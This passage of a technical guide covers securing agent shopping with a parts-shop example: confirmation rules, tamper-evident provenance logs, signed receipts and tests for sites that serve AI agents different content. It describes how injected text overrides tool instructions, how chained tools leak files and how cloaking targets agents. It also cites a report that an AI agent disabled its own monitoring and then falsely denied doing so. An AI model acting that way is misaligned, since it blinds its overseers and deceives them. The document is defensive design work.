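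These results may not carry over to Chrome. The test replaced Chrome's own WebMCP with a polyfill, a script that imitates a browser feature, and the agent ran outside the browser. The defences also relied on simulated sources. In a real browser, an advertising company's script normally runs with the same rights as the code of the page that loads it, so Chrome would need another way to tell the two apart. The parts shop can avoid much of the problem by keeping other companies' scripts off pages that register tools, especially the checkout. This also protects customers who type in their own card details.

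### Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

A set of tools can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with it. Zha and colleagues built a scanner for MCP server code and ran it on 10,121 servers containing 90,200 tools. It looked for faults in single tools and for cases where one tool creates a file or changes a setting that another tool then relies on. The researchers tested a sample of the reported problems on isolated machines.

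One case involved a widely used server that lets agents control a browser. Its ordinary functions for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file could be combined to send a private file from the user's computer to an outside website. The vendor at first considered the report of this problem out of scope, then fixed the file handling about two weeks later.

On 100 sampled servers, the scanner reported 20 harmful combinations, and the researchers confirmed 19. They then ran only the last tool of each confirmed combination, from the same starting state. The harmful effect did not occur in any of the 19 cases, so testing that tool alone would have missed them all.

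It is much less certain how common such combinations are. The 19 cases came from only nine servers. Across all the servers, the scanner reported 8,422 combinations, but most are unconfirmed. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the reported combinations but none of the 20 in the sample, so the high confirmation rate may not apply to large servers. The scanner also misses some problems. With its filters off, it found eight more combinations that the researchers could confirm, along with many more false alarms. It didn't examine combinations across servers, although a customer's agent may be connected to several.

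The parts shop could create a problem like this without noticing. A `change_address` tool is harmless on its own, and so is a `place_order` tool that sends small orders to the customer's saved address without asking for confirmation. But an agent with both can change the address and send parts to a stranger. The rule for ordering therefore has to depend on recent changes to the account.

### Confirmation rules for the parts shop

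The shop can set its rules by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it:

| Action | What the shop requires |
|---|---|
| Search parts, read prices and delivery terms | Nothing, apart from a limit on the number of requests |
| Fill a basket | The basket's identifier |
| Order for up to 60 euros to a long-standing address | A standing permission from the customer |
| Order for more, or to a new address | The customer's confirmation of that order |
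| Refund to the original payment method | The customer's confirmation |
| Refund to a new account | A member of staff, who contacts the customer first |

The customer grants the standing permission on the shop's own website, where the agent can't rewrite the terms. The permission should apply to one agent, expire after a few months and limit total monthly spending. With only a limit of 60 euros per order, a misdirected agent could place ten orders and spend 600 euros within minutes. A monthly limit of 150 euros would cap that loss at 150 euros. A change of address should also suspend the permission for, say, two weeks, so that an agent can't call `change_address` and then immediately use the permission to call `place_order`.

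The server has to enforce all of this, because an injected sentence can override an instruction in a tool description, such as "ask before ordering". Lee and colleagues also recommend explicit consent for payments and other high-risk actions.

When a shop asks the customer to confirm an order through MCP's `input_required` result, the question passes through the agent's own software, so the shop has to trust that software to show it to a person. That is acceptable for an 80-euro order that the customer can still cancel. For larger sums, the shop should ask through a channel that the agent doesn't control, such as the shop's app on the customer's phone. An emailed link isn't enough if the agent can read the customer's email. The confirmation screen should take the part, the total and the address from the shop's database, because a misdirected agent could write a misleading summary.

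For a refund to a new account, the employee should confirm the request by calling a phone number that was on file before it arrived. A bank transfer to a stranger is hard to recover, and a small shop gets few enough of these requests to check each one. Asking for confirmation of every action would be worse, because a customer who has to approve every search will soon approve everything without reading it.

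### The objection to identifying agents

Many people who work on web standards don't want agents to have to identify themselves. Nottingham collected the arguments for the IETF in April 2026, in a draft that has since expired. One is that if sites came to expect a signature from every agent, new agents would be harder to launch, and the market could concentrate in a few companies. Another is that the technical requirements would favour well-resourced organisations. A third is that sites would gain too much power over how people read the web, including people who use accessibility tools or agents.

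Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, give examples of how sites could use that power. A government site could block a bot that tracks law enforcement activity, a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop could block one that compares prices. People would also lose the ability to collect web pages anonymously with automated tools.

One reply is that sites already block agents by network address, which is also unfair. A small operator that rents cloud servers loses its reputation whenever its addresses change, while a large company can afford to own its addresses. A signature would let the small operator keep its reputation. Nottingham also notes that some bots have more power than the sites they visit. Meunier and Major answer that signing is voluntary, and that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself shouldn't use their protocol.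 The protocol does make signing voluntary, but that won't reassure a small operator if large sites start turning away unsigned requests.

In a draft, Rescorla and Barnes propose a technical compromise in which an approval body checks each operator and issues it a credential. The agent proves to a site that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site can limit the number of requests per agent, but it can't use the credential to single out an agent or link two visits. The approval bodies would become gatekeepers themselves, and one of the draft's sample policies is a $100 fee. The draft is at an early stage and has had no significant security analysis.

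Under the compromise, sites can't use allow lists or block lists, or audit a particular agent's behaviour. It could therefore work for reading, where the parts shop only needs to prevent overload, but not for ordering, where the shop may have to explain a charge later. The shop can let unsigned agents read its catalogue and ask for identification only when one places an order, since the customer has to give a name and an address then anyway. Web Bot Auth doesn't require other sites to be as open, so a large retailer could still use the same signatures to keep price-comparison agents out.

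## Recording what the agent read and did

A valid access token can show who was allowed to place an order, but not which price the agent read beforehand. If the customer later complains that the pump seal cost 45 euros, somebody needs a provenance log. The agent operator's software is best placed to write most of it, because every message between the model and the outside world passes through that software. For any step of the task, the log should answer six questions:

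1. What did the agent receive?
2. Where did it come from?
3. When did it arrive?
4. Which version was it?
5. Under whose permission did the agent act?
6. Which action or statement followed?

An ordinary web server log records the address and the time, but usually not the content the server sent or the permission the customer gave the agent. A link to the product page doesn't help much, because the price may have changed by the time the customer complains.

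### An order in the W3C PROV model

W3C PROV is a standard model for describing where data came from. It has three core classes: an entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or any kind of software responsible for an activity. The customer therefore counts as an agent too. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) builds on these classes to describe workflows that include AI agents.

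| PROV class | In the order for P-1042 |
|---|---|
| Entity | The customer's instruction, the `find_part` result, the preview, order EP-20418 |
| Activity | The calls to `find_part`, `create_basket`, `preview_order` and `place_order` |
| Agent | The customer, the shopping agent, the shop |

PROV links these with named relations. In simplified notation, the last step of the order is:

```
used(place_order_call, preview)
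wasGeneratedBy(order_EP-20418, place_order_call)
wasAssociatedWith(place_order_call, shopping_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(shopping_agent, customer-5521)
```

A reviewer can start from the order and follow the relations back to the preview the agent used and the customer it acted for.

PROV has no built-in relation for one thing supporting another. This matters because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. If the agent orders seal P-1042 after reading a customer review claiming that it fits every dishwasher, the review may have influenced the order, but it's poor evidence that the seal fits. The survey treats support as a separate relation, and it marks a link as a "candidate" where a log shows only that content from a source may have reached a claim. A provenance log should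 also distinguish support from influence, or a reviewer may take everything the agent read as evidence for what it did.

### A log record for one price

This is the operator's record of the agent reading the price, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "record": 2,
  "task_id": "task-7f31",
  "call_id": "call-01",
  "source": "https://parts.example/mcp",
  "human_page": "https://parts.example/parts/P-1042",
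  "sent_at": "2026-12-05T10:12:31.204Z",
  "received_at": "2026-12-05T10:12:31.498Z",
  "tool": "find_part",
  "tool_definition_hash": "sha256:c07d...",
  "arguments": { "query": "P-1042" },
  "result": {
    "sku": "P-1042",
    "name": "Pump seal",
    "price": "38.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "in_stock": 6,
    "catalogue_version": "2026-12-05.3"
  },
  "content_hash": "sha256:5be1...",
  "stored_copy": "store://replies/5be1...",
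  "on_behalf_of": "customer-5521",
  "permission": "none needed for search",
  "previous_hash": "sha256:a90c..."
}
```

The content hash is a short fingerprint of the exact bytes that arrived. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters, and changing one digit of the price changes the hash completely. Reordering the fields also changes the hash, so the software has to save the reply before reformatting it. Web pages are harder to compare this way because many contain a session code or a timestamp, so two customers who see the same price may receive pages with different hashes.

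A hash can confirm that a stored copy of a page hasn't changed, but nobody can rebuild the page from the hash, so the operator needs to keep the copy too. The record also includes a hash of the tool's definition because a misleading description can redirect an agent, and a reviewer may need to know which description the model had.

The order's record should also include the token's scope, a hash of the token and the time of the customer's confirmation. It should never include the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token to place orders.

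The price record doesn't answer the sixth question, because the software writes it before anything has followed. Later records have to point back instead. The record for `place_order` could contain:

```json
"based_on": {
  "in_model_input": ["call-01", "call-02", "call-03"],
  "named_by_model": ["call-03"]
}
```

The software can fill in the first list reliably, because it assembled the model's input. The second list is only the model's own account of what it relied on.

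The software should save each result before passing it to the model. Otherwise a crash could leave an action in the log without the information that led to it. For `place_order`, the software should write one record before sending the call and another when the reply arrives. If the connection drops in between, the log will contain the attempt and its `order_key` but no outcome, and the shop can look up the key to check whether the order was placed.

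### What a browsing agent can record

If the agent bought the seal by browsing, the operator's record of the same moment might be:

```json
{
  "step": 7,
  "url": "https://parts.example/parts/P-1042",
  "captured_at": "2026-12-05T10:12:44.310Z",
  "screenshot": "store://screens/e41b...",
  "screenshot_hash": "sha256:e41b...",
  "action": { "type": "click", "x": 912, "y": 540 }
}
```

The screenshot can show that 38 euros was on the screen, but not that the model read it correctly, and the coordinates don't identify the button. But the screenshot does preserve the photograph of the seal and any warning beside it, which the `find_part` result leaves out.

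Browsing records are much more useful if the operator saves the accessibility tree with each screenshot and logs the name of each clicked element. A reviewer can then search for entries such as "Clicked button 'Add to basket'", although the log will contain the wrong name if the button is mislabelled.

### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Many operators already collect records of another kind to find slow or failing steps. A span describes one timed operation, such as a tool call, with its start, end and other details. A trace is the set of spans from one task, arranged as a tree. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software produces them. In the example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an `invoke_agent` span sits at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. For the pump seal, the tree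 would be:

```
invoke_agent shopping
  chat
  execute_tool find_part
  chat
  execute_tool create_basket
  chat
  execute_tool preview_order
  chat
  execute_tool place_order
  chat
```

By default, this trace would not contain the price. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and call identifier, but makes its arguments and result opt-in because they may be sensitive. Prompts and answers are also opt-in. An operator who installs tracing with the default settings could show that the agent called `find_part` and how long the call took, but not what it returned.

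OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the content. The software can put it directly on the spans, which suits testing, or save it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second way for production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content. The April 2026 version of the document still had a "TODO" in place of instructions for writing these references. An operator could use the `content_hash` and `stored_copy` fields from the log record above, but other companies' software wouldn't recognise them.

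Even with all content recording switched on, important parts of a provenance log are missing. The standard fields for a tool call don't include a content hash, the version of the source or the customer's permission. For searches of a document collection, the conventions can record each document's identifier and relevance score, but not which passage supported which sentence of the answer. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of runs to save money, so they may have discarded the record of the disputed order.

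The conventions are also still changing. Datadog (2026) reported that version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) says that repository had no official release as of 21 August, and everything in it had the status "Development". Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* sensibly advises operators to pin the version their software uses and to plan for renamed fields.

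Tracing is still worth having. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP include a way to pass a trace identifier from the client to the server. If both sides support it, the operator's and the shop's records of a tool call share an identifier, so nobody has to match them by time. The operator can use the trace as an index to the task and keep the provenance log as a separate, complete record.

### Hash chains

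Anyone with permission to edit an ordinary log could change 38.00 to 45.00 without leaving a sign. A hash chain makes the change detectable by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n−1) followed by record(n) )
```

SHA-256 is too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule to show how the chain behaves. We get each record's fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the amount in cents, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. The first record uses 0 as its previous fingerprint. The last column shows what the fingerprints should be after someone changes the first price to 45.00.

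| Record | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `find_part` price | 38.00 | 809 | 512 |
| 2. `preview_order` total | 42.90 | 980 | 895 |
| 3. `place_order` total | 42.90 | 183 | 585 |

If the forger changes only the price, an auditor who recalculates the first fingerprint gets 512, while the log still contains 809. If the forger corrects that fingerprint, the second one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

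The toy rule is easy to cheat because a price of 47.97 also gives 809. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value.

A forger who controls the whole log can still recalculate every later hash and produce a consistent chain. Giving the latest hash to someone outside the forger's control makes this detectable. If that person holds the hash 183 and the rewritten chain ends in 585, the mismatch reveals the forgery. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this. The parts shop could email the day's last hash to its accountant every evening, which costs nothing and makes later changes to the records before it detectable. Until the email is sent, a forger could still change that morning's records undetected.

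The problem is much older than AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* cites a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee on protecting an audit log's earlier entries from someone who breaks in later. Agent developers seem to have been slow to use such methods. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed, although they selected that work by following citations from 15 starting works and may have missed some systems.

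### Merkle proofs

To check one record in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from that record to the latest one held outside. A Merkle tree shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four records:

```
A = hash(record 1)      B = hash(record 2)
C = hash(record 3)      D = hash(record 4)

AB = hash(A followed by B)
CD = hash(C followed by D)

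root = hash(AB followed by CD)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the shop gives the auditor the record and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor hashes the record to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get a root. If this matches the root the shop published earlier, record 3 was in the tree and hasn't changed.

Proving that one record is in a log of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't have to see the other records, so the shop can prove one customer's order without revealing anyone else's. A shop with a few hundred agent orders a year doesn't need a tree, because a computer can recheck its whole chain in well under a second.

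Hash chains and Merkle trees can prove that records haven't changed since somebody outside received the hash, but not that the records were true. If `find_part` returned last week's price, the log preserves that price unchanged.

They don't prove that the log is complete either. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) describes a log service that returns ten matching records when twenty exist. All ten pass every check, and the person asking can't tell that ten are missing. Figuera suggests three remedies: downloading the whole log and searching it locally, sending the records to several independent logs, or having the log service sign a statement that its list is exhaustive. None of these can recover an event that nobody recorded.

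### Receipts from the site

The agent shouldn't be the only author of its log. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent falsely denied removing a monitoring tool. A prompt injection or an ordinary bug can also make an agent's account wrong.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, published by Chan, Ezell and colleagues in January 2024, was an early proposal for outside records. They discussed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and how companies that supply tools or computing power could help when people run agents themselves. They also warned about the effects on privacy and the concentration of power.

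The simplest improvement is to let the software around the model write the log. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), that software signs a receipt for every tool call, covering the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. Fixed rules also extract facts such as prices and dates from the output, so a program can compare them with the agent's statements. Checking the agent's report against the receipts reveals calls it invented or left out. These checks catch a model that invents a price, but not an operator who alters the software or its records.

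Figuera's answer is to have the service that receives the call sign the receipt. In his protocol, Sello, it works like this:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the action, the result status, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs the encrypted version and sends it to a public log.
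5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The operator can't forge a receipt without the service's signing key. In Figuera's test on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and the signed receipt was 467 bytes. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The test used a simulated log, so these times don't include the delay of sending a receipt to a real public log.

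Figuera acknowledges that no service had adopted Sello as of May 2026 and that services have little reason to. He also notes that a service can sign a false receipt, and that an agent that buys the seal elsewhere leaves no receipt at the parts shop.

He exaggerates how different Sello is from its competitors, though. His comparison table scores seven other systems and credits none of them with having the receiving service sign. Yet he writes that Signet, an open project for MCP, added a feature in which the MCP server signs receipts with its own key. Signet lacks Sello's public log, but it shares Sello's most important idea.

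The parts shop can get most of the benefit without Sello or a public log. It can sign a small receipt, keep one copy and return another with the order result:

```json
{
  "action": "place_order",
  "order_number": "EP-20418",
  "basket_id": "bsk_70c2",
  "sku": "P-1042",
  "unit_price_eur": "38.00",
  "total_eur": "42.90",
  "request_hash": "sha256:77d2...",
  "result_hash": "sha256:1fa8...",
  "placed_at": "2026-12-05T10:14:09Z",
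  "key_id": "parts-2026-12",
  "signature": "Qm4x..."
}
```

This receipt includes the prices because a customer who has lost the original reply can't recover them from a hash alone. The result hash has to cover the result without the receipt, since a receipt can't contain a hash of itself. The shop and the operator should agree on exactly which bytes to hash. If their hashes then match, both have recorded the same reply.

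The receipt binds the shop as well. If someone at the shop later changes the price in the database to 45 euros, the operator still has the signed total of 42.90 euros. This may discourage some shops from issuing receipts, but a shop that regularly loses disputes for lack of evidence has a good reason to issue them.

For a browsing agent, the shop can put the same receipt on the confirmation page as a download. Neither side's log is complete without the other's:

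| Information | Operator's log | Shop's log |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's instruction | Yes | No |
| Tool call and reply | Yes | Yes |
| Everything else in the model's input | Yes | No |
| Price in the database at that moment | Only if the reply included it | Yes |
| Whether the shop charged the customer | Only if the reply included it | Yes |
| What the agent told the customer afterwards | Yes | No |

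### Storage cost and personal data

Storing an agent's records is cheap for a small shop. If an order involves four tool calls and each record, including the reply, takes up 5 kilobytes, 1,000 orders a month produce 20 megabytes. A browsing agent that saves 15 screenshots of 500 kilobytes per order produces 7.5 gigabytes a month at the same volume. After a year, the screenshots total 90 gigabytes, which cost less than 2 dollars a month to store at a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte.

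Large operators can have much bigger bills, often because they save the same text repeatedly. The model's input usually contains the whole history of the task, so an operator that saves the full input at every turn stores the first tool result again each time. Over 20 turns that each add one new piece of text, it saves 210 pieces instead of 20. The operator can avoid this by storing each piece once under its hash and recording each turn as a list of hashes.

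Personal data is the harder problem. A customer might write, "Send it to my mother's flat, I'm in hospital until Friday." The shop needs the address but not the reason, while the operator's log contains both. A screenshot may also show the customer's other orders. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so each kind of record should have its own deletion date. The shop and the operator could start with these:

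| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that led to no order | 30 days | Long enough to find faults in the tools |
| Screenshots and full model inputs | 90 days | Most likely to contain unrelated personal data |
| Order records and stored replies | 2 years | EU sellers are liable for faulty goods for at least this long |
| Signed receipts | As long as the invoice | They document the same sale |

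Deleting a record from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain. An operator can avoid this by storing personal data outside the chain and putting only its hash in the chained record. The operator can then delete the data, and the chain still passes every check.

A plain hash may not hide short pieces of data. There are only 100,000 five-digit postcodes, and a computer can hash all of them almost instantly to find the one that matches. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete both together.

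Encryption doesn't hide everything in a public log either. In Sello, anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. If one of those services were a clinic, that alone could reveal something about the owner. For a parts shop, private copies kept by both sides are safer than a public log and good enough for most disputes.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

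The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Act doesn't require hash chains or signed receipts.

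These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applications. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

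An agent that orders pump seals isn't on the high-risk list, so neither the shop nor the agent's operator would have to keep these logs under the Act. From December 2027, the shop would probably have to keep the logs of any agent it used to shortlist applicants for a warehouse job.

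## Giving people a view that matches what the agent received

Suppose an agent tells a customer that a pump seal costs 35 euros, but the product page lists it at 38. The agent may have repeated exactly what the shop sent it in a tool result or a Markdown copy, but the customer never sees those and concludes that the agent got it wrong. The two versions have lost content parity, meaning they no longer state the same facts. The operator's log can show what the agent received, but few customers will ask for it. They need a readable view of the same information, and the shop needs to find out when its versions differ.

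### Accidental differences

Many differences are accidental. A cache may still hold a Markdown copy with last month's price, or a tool may round a delivery charge of 4.90 euros to 5. A missing caveat is harder to notice. If `find_part` leaves out the page's note that the seal fits only dishwashers made after 2019, the customer may get the wrong part even though everything the agent received is true.

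API Evangelist (2026), a blog about APIs, found that the Markdown version it offered agents was a raw source file that began with publishing settings and had no headline.

Sites without a separate version can have a similar problem with agents that don't run scripts. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which 99 of 274 fintech homepages returned less than 80% of their content to a plain request. In ModPageSpeed's *Can AI read your website?*, 403 of 711 heavily linked sites looked nearly empty without scripts.

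### Time magazine's pages for agents

Cloaking means deliberately giving agents different content from people. The best-documented case is Time magazine, which began selling advertisements aimed at AI agents in summer 2026. *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes requesting one article repeatedly and changing only the user-agent string. The server returned 303,235 bytes of HTML for Chrome's string and 13,409 bytes of Markdown for that of Anthropic's ClaudeBot. On a page about inventions, the Markdown included a bank's questions and answers about itself, which weren't on the page served to people.

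Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found these ads on about a quarter of the pages he requested. On those pages, the ad made up 41% to 70% of what the agent received. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the advertiser approves each ad as a PDF, so it gets a readable view of the version agents receive, while Time's readers don't.

The ads carry a "sponsored content" label, but Lane points out that software often splits a long page into pieces before a model reads it, so a piece from the middle of the ad has no label. Fast Company Middle East adds that no settled standard requires an AI system to pass the label on to its user.

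Lane's first attempt also shows how easily a test like this can go wrong. He used the command-line program curl and concluded that Time blocked several agents. When he sent the same user-agent strings from Python, Time returned Markdown with ads. He suspects that the way curl opens a secure connection identified it as a script. The same problem may explain why Schmalbach reported two of OpenAI's agents as blocked.

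Google's spam policy defines cloaking as showing search engines and users different content "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". According to PPC Land, Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies also cover AI answers in its search results. But Time sends Google's crawler the same page it sends people, so it's not clear that the policy applies to pages that only other companies' agents receive.

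### How often sites treat agents differently

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to a client when it identified itself as Chrome and when it used other names. They kept the software and network the same and requested up to three pages from each site in October 2026.

Ordinary pages change between visits because of rotating headlines, timestamps and advertisements. To measure this, the researchers requested each page as Chrome at the start and end of every series, and once at a random point in between. The extra request was a control, because the visitor's name could not have caused any difference in it. A simple comparison of two copies flagged 7.2% of sites in this control, almost as many as the 7.7% to 8.9% it flagged for AI agents. After the researchers allowed for ordinary change, the control rate fell to 0.9%.

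| Name the client gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that sent different content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

The unknown bot also received different content on 2.9% of sites, so an AI name raises that share by at most 1.7 percentage points. Many of the altered pages were only shorter or simpler. The researchers checked the suspicious text by hand and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two had documentation for coding agents, one had an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth was a news publisher whose sponsored pages match the reports about Time.

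Refusals are much more common, and they leave the agent with no page while its user can open the site normally. But most of these sites seem to refuse because they can't verify that the request comes from the agent it names. When the researchers used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had been denied to their imitation of it, the real fetcher received 77% of them.

When an agent and a browser receive different content from the same page, the difference usually matters. Six models answered questions using the browser's copy and the agent's copy. When the agent's copy was shortened, the answers differed materially 61 to 78 percentage points more often than they did between two ordinary Chrome copies. When its text was replaced, they differed 31 to 60 points more often.

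This study would miss most cloaking that a site reserves for verified agents, because the researchers couldn't send requests from an AI company's own network. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes another way a site could evade an audit. The site may be able to recognise the model behind an agent from how the agent behaves on the page, and could then mislead only that model. An auditor using a different model would see nothing wrong.

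### Three designs for a matching view

| Design | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One source generates both versions | Both versions start from the same facts | One copy is out of date or leaves out a field |
| A readable display of the data the agent received | The person sees the agent's data, errors included | The data itself is wrong |
| A shared screen | The person can watch the agent's actions change the page | Nobody is watching |

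The parts shop can use one database as the source for the product page, the JSON-LD, the Markdown copy and the `find_part` result. API Evangelist fixed its broken version similarly, by adding a build step that writes a clean Markdown copy beside every page. The page people see and the data agents receive can still differ if the shop caches them separately. Printing the catalogue version on both makes an old copy easy to spot.

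For the second design, the operator's software puts the stored reply into a fixed template:

```
What the agent received       4 December 2026, 15:20:07 UTC
Source       parts.example, find_part
Part         Pump seal P-1042
Price        35.00 EUR
In stock     6
Catalogue    2026-11-28.1

[Show original reply]   [Open product page]
```

The customer can see that the agent didn't invent the price and that the catalogue was six days old. A template should generate this display, because a language model could repeat the agent's mistake or omit a field. The template should also show fields it doesn't recognise, or a sentence addressed to agents could stay hidden from the customer.

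The display has to show the text that reached the model, which may be less than the site sent. If the software passed on only part of Time's page, a view of the whole page would include a "sponsored content" label that the model never received.

The shop can help by giving the Markdown copy its own address and linking to it from the product page. If the shop offers Markdown only through content negotiation, a customer who opens the same address in an ordinary browser gets HTML.

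A shared screen works through page tools that run the site's own code. In an example from *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* (Jones, 2026), an agent's search updates the same results that the visitor sees. A tool can also fill in a form and leave the final click to the person. But the tool sends the agent a separate result, so the page could show 38 euros while the agent receives 35. A shared screen also doesn't keep a record.

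The parts shop should start with a single source, because it prevents many of the errors. The operator should add the readable display for customers who want to check something later. A shared screen is most useful before a purchase.

### MCP Apps and A2UI

A customer who orders through a chat assistant may never open the shop's page. MCP Apps lets an MCP server add an interactive display to the conversation. A tool's definition includes the display's address, and the assistant loads the display in a sandboxed frame, which keeps the display's code separate from the assistant's own. The parts shop could give `preview_order` a display showing the total, the delivery address and the photograph that the text result leaves out.

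Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) announced MCP Apps in January as the protocol's first official extension and called it ready for production. WorkOS's *MCP Apps are here* (2026) listed Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and VS Code as compatible clients. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks' *MCP Apps* (2026) rated the extension "Assess", a recommendation to look into a technology before committing to it. The display appears only in clients that support the extension, so nanoHUB's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)* advises developers to get their plain tools working first.

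A2UI, an open format from Google, lets an agent describe a display as data. The agent might ask for a card with a picture, a price and a button. The customer's app draws the card with its own components, so it doesn't have to run code from another company's agent. A2UI is an early-stage public preview, according to its code repository, which lists version 0.9.1 as the production release and 1.0 as a release candidate. The project's specification site already lists 1.0 as current. Developers should use 0.9.1 until both list the same current version.

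Neither format guarantees that people see what the agent received. An MCP tool result can contain both text and structured data, so the display might show 38 euros from one while the model reads 35 euros in the other. With A2UI, the agent supplies the values, so the display can repeat the agent's mistake. In both cases, the operator's display of the stored reply is better evidence of what the agent received.

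### A parity test for the parts shop

The shop can check its own versions with a short program:

1. Request the product page twice as an ordinary browser, a minute apart. Any differences are ordinary change.
2. Request the agent's version, then request the product page a third time.
3. Extract the fields and values from each copy and write them in the same form. For example, "€38.00" and "38.00 EUR" both become a price of 38.00 and a currency of EUR.
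4. Count a value as a match if it appears in any of the three page copies. List everything else, including fields that only one version has.

In this example, the agent's version contains an old price:

| Field | Product page, three requests | Agent's version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part number | P-1042 each time | P-1042 | Match |
| Price | 38.00 each time | 35.00 | Mismatch |
| Currency | EUR each time | EUR | Match |
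| VAT | Included each time | Not stated | Mismatch |
| In stock | 6, 6, 5 | 6 | Match |
| Delivery | 4.90 each time | 4.90 | Match |

Someone bought a seal during the test, so the stock changed from 6 to 5. A program that compared the agent's version only with the last page copy would have reported a false mismatch. The comparison itself takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def mismatches(page_copies, agent_copy):
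    found = []
    for field in set(agent_copy).union(*page_copies):
        page_values = {copy.get(field) for copy in page_copies}
        if agent_copy.get(field) not in page_values:
            found.append((field, page_values, agent_copy.get(field)))
    return found
```

Two of the six fields don't match, but a match score of 67% isn't very informative, because a wrong price does more harm than a missing VAT note. The shop should allow no mismatches in prices, stock, delivery or compatibility, and investigate any it finds.

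The next step is to look up the price in the database. If the price there is 38 euros, the agent's version is out of date, and if it is 35 euros, the product page is. The missing VAT note doesn't explain the gap, because removing Germany's 19% VAT from 38 euros would give 31.93 euros.

Until the shop fixes the price, an agent may quote the customer a total of 39.90 euros with delivery, while `preview_order` returns 42.90. A customer who has to confirm the order can catch the difference. A customer who gave the agent standing permission for orders up to 60 euros might not notice until the payment goes through.

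A general cloaking detector would probably miss this error. Chen and colleagues' program compares the five-word sequences in two texts and flags a difference of more than 5%. One changed number affects only five sequences, so the difference stays below that limit on a page of more than about 200 words. The program also looks for added text, but ignores additions as short as a price.

The shop should run its test on every part each night. If it checks 200 of its 2,000 parts at random and finds no mismatches, nearly 30 parts could still have one. It should also occasionally run the test from outside its own network with two different programs, and ask a real assistant to open a product page, because its security service may treat each of these visitors differently.

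### Whether a second version is worth maintaining

People who work for search engines mostly advise against separate versions for agents. In its May 2026 guide, Google tells site owners that they don't need Markdown copies or llms.txt files for its AI search features. A later update, quoted by Search Engine Journal, says that these files neither help nor harm a site's ranking and that owners can keep them for other services.

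The main objection to separate versions for language models is the extra work. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Cautions Against Markdown Versions Of Websites For AI SEO*, Google's John Mueller points out that people complain when a page is broken, but nobody reports a broken version for language models. His colleague Martin Splitt compares it to dynamic rendering, an earlier practice of giving crawlers a separate version of a page, which often caused more problems than it solved. PPC Land (2026) reports that Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, asked Mueller and Fabrice Canel of Microsoft Bing on social media about separate pages for language models. Canel replied that Bing would crawl both versions anyway to check that they were similar.

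PPC Land concludes from the two replies that showing bots different content breaks search policies regardless of intent, but Google's definition of cloaking includes an intent to manipulate and mislead.

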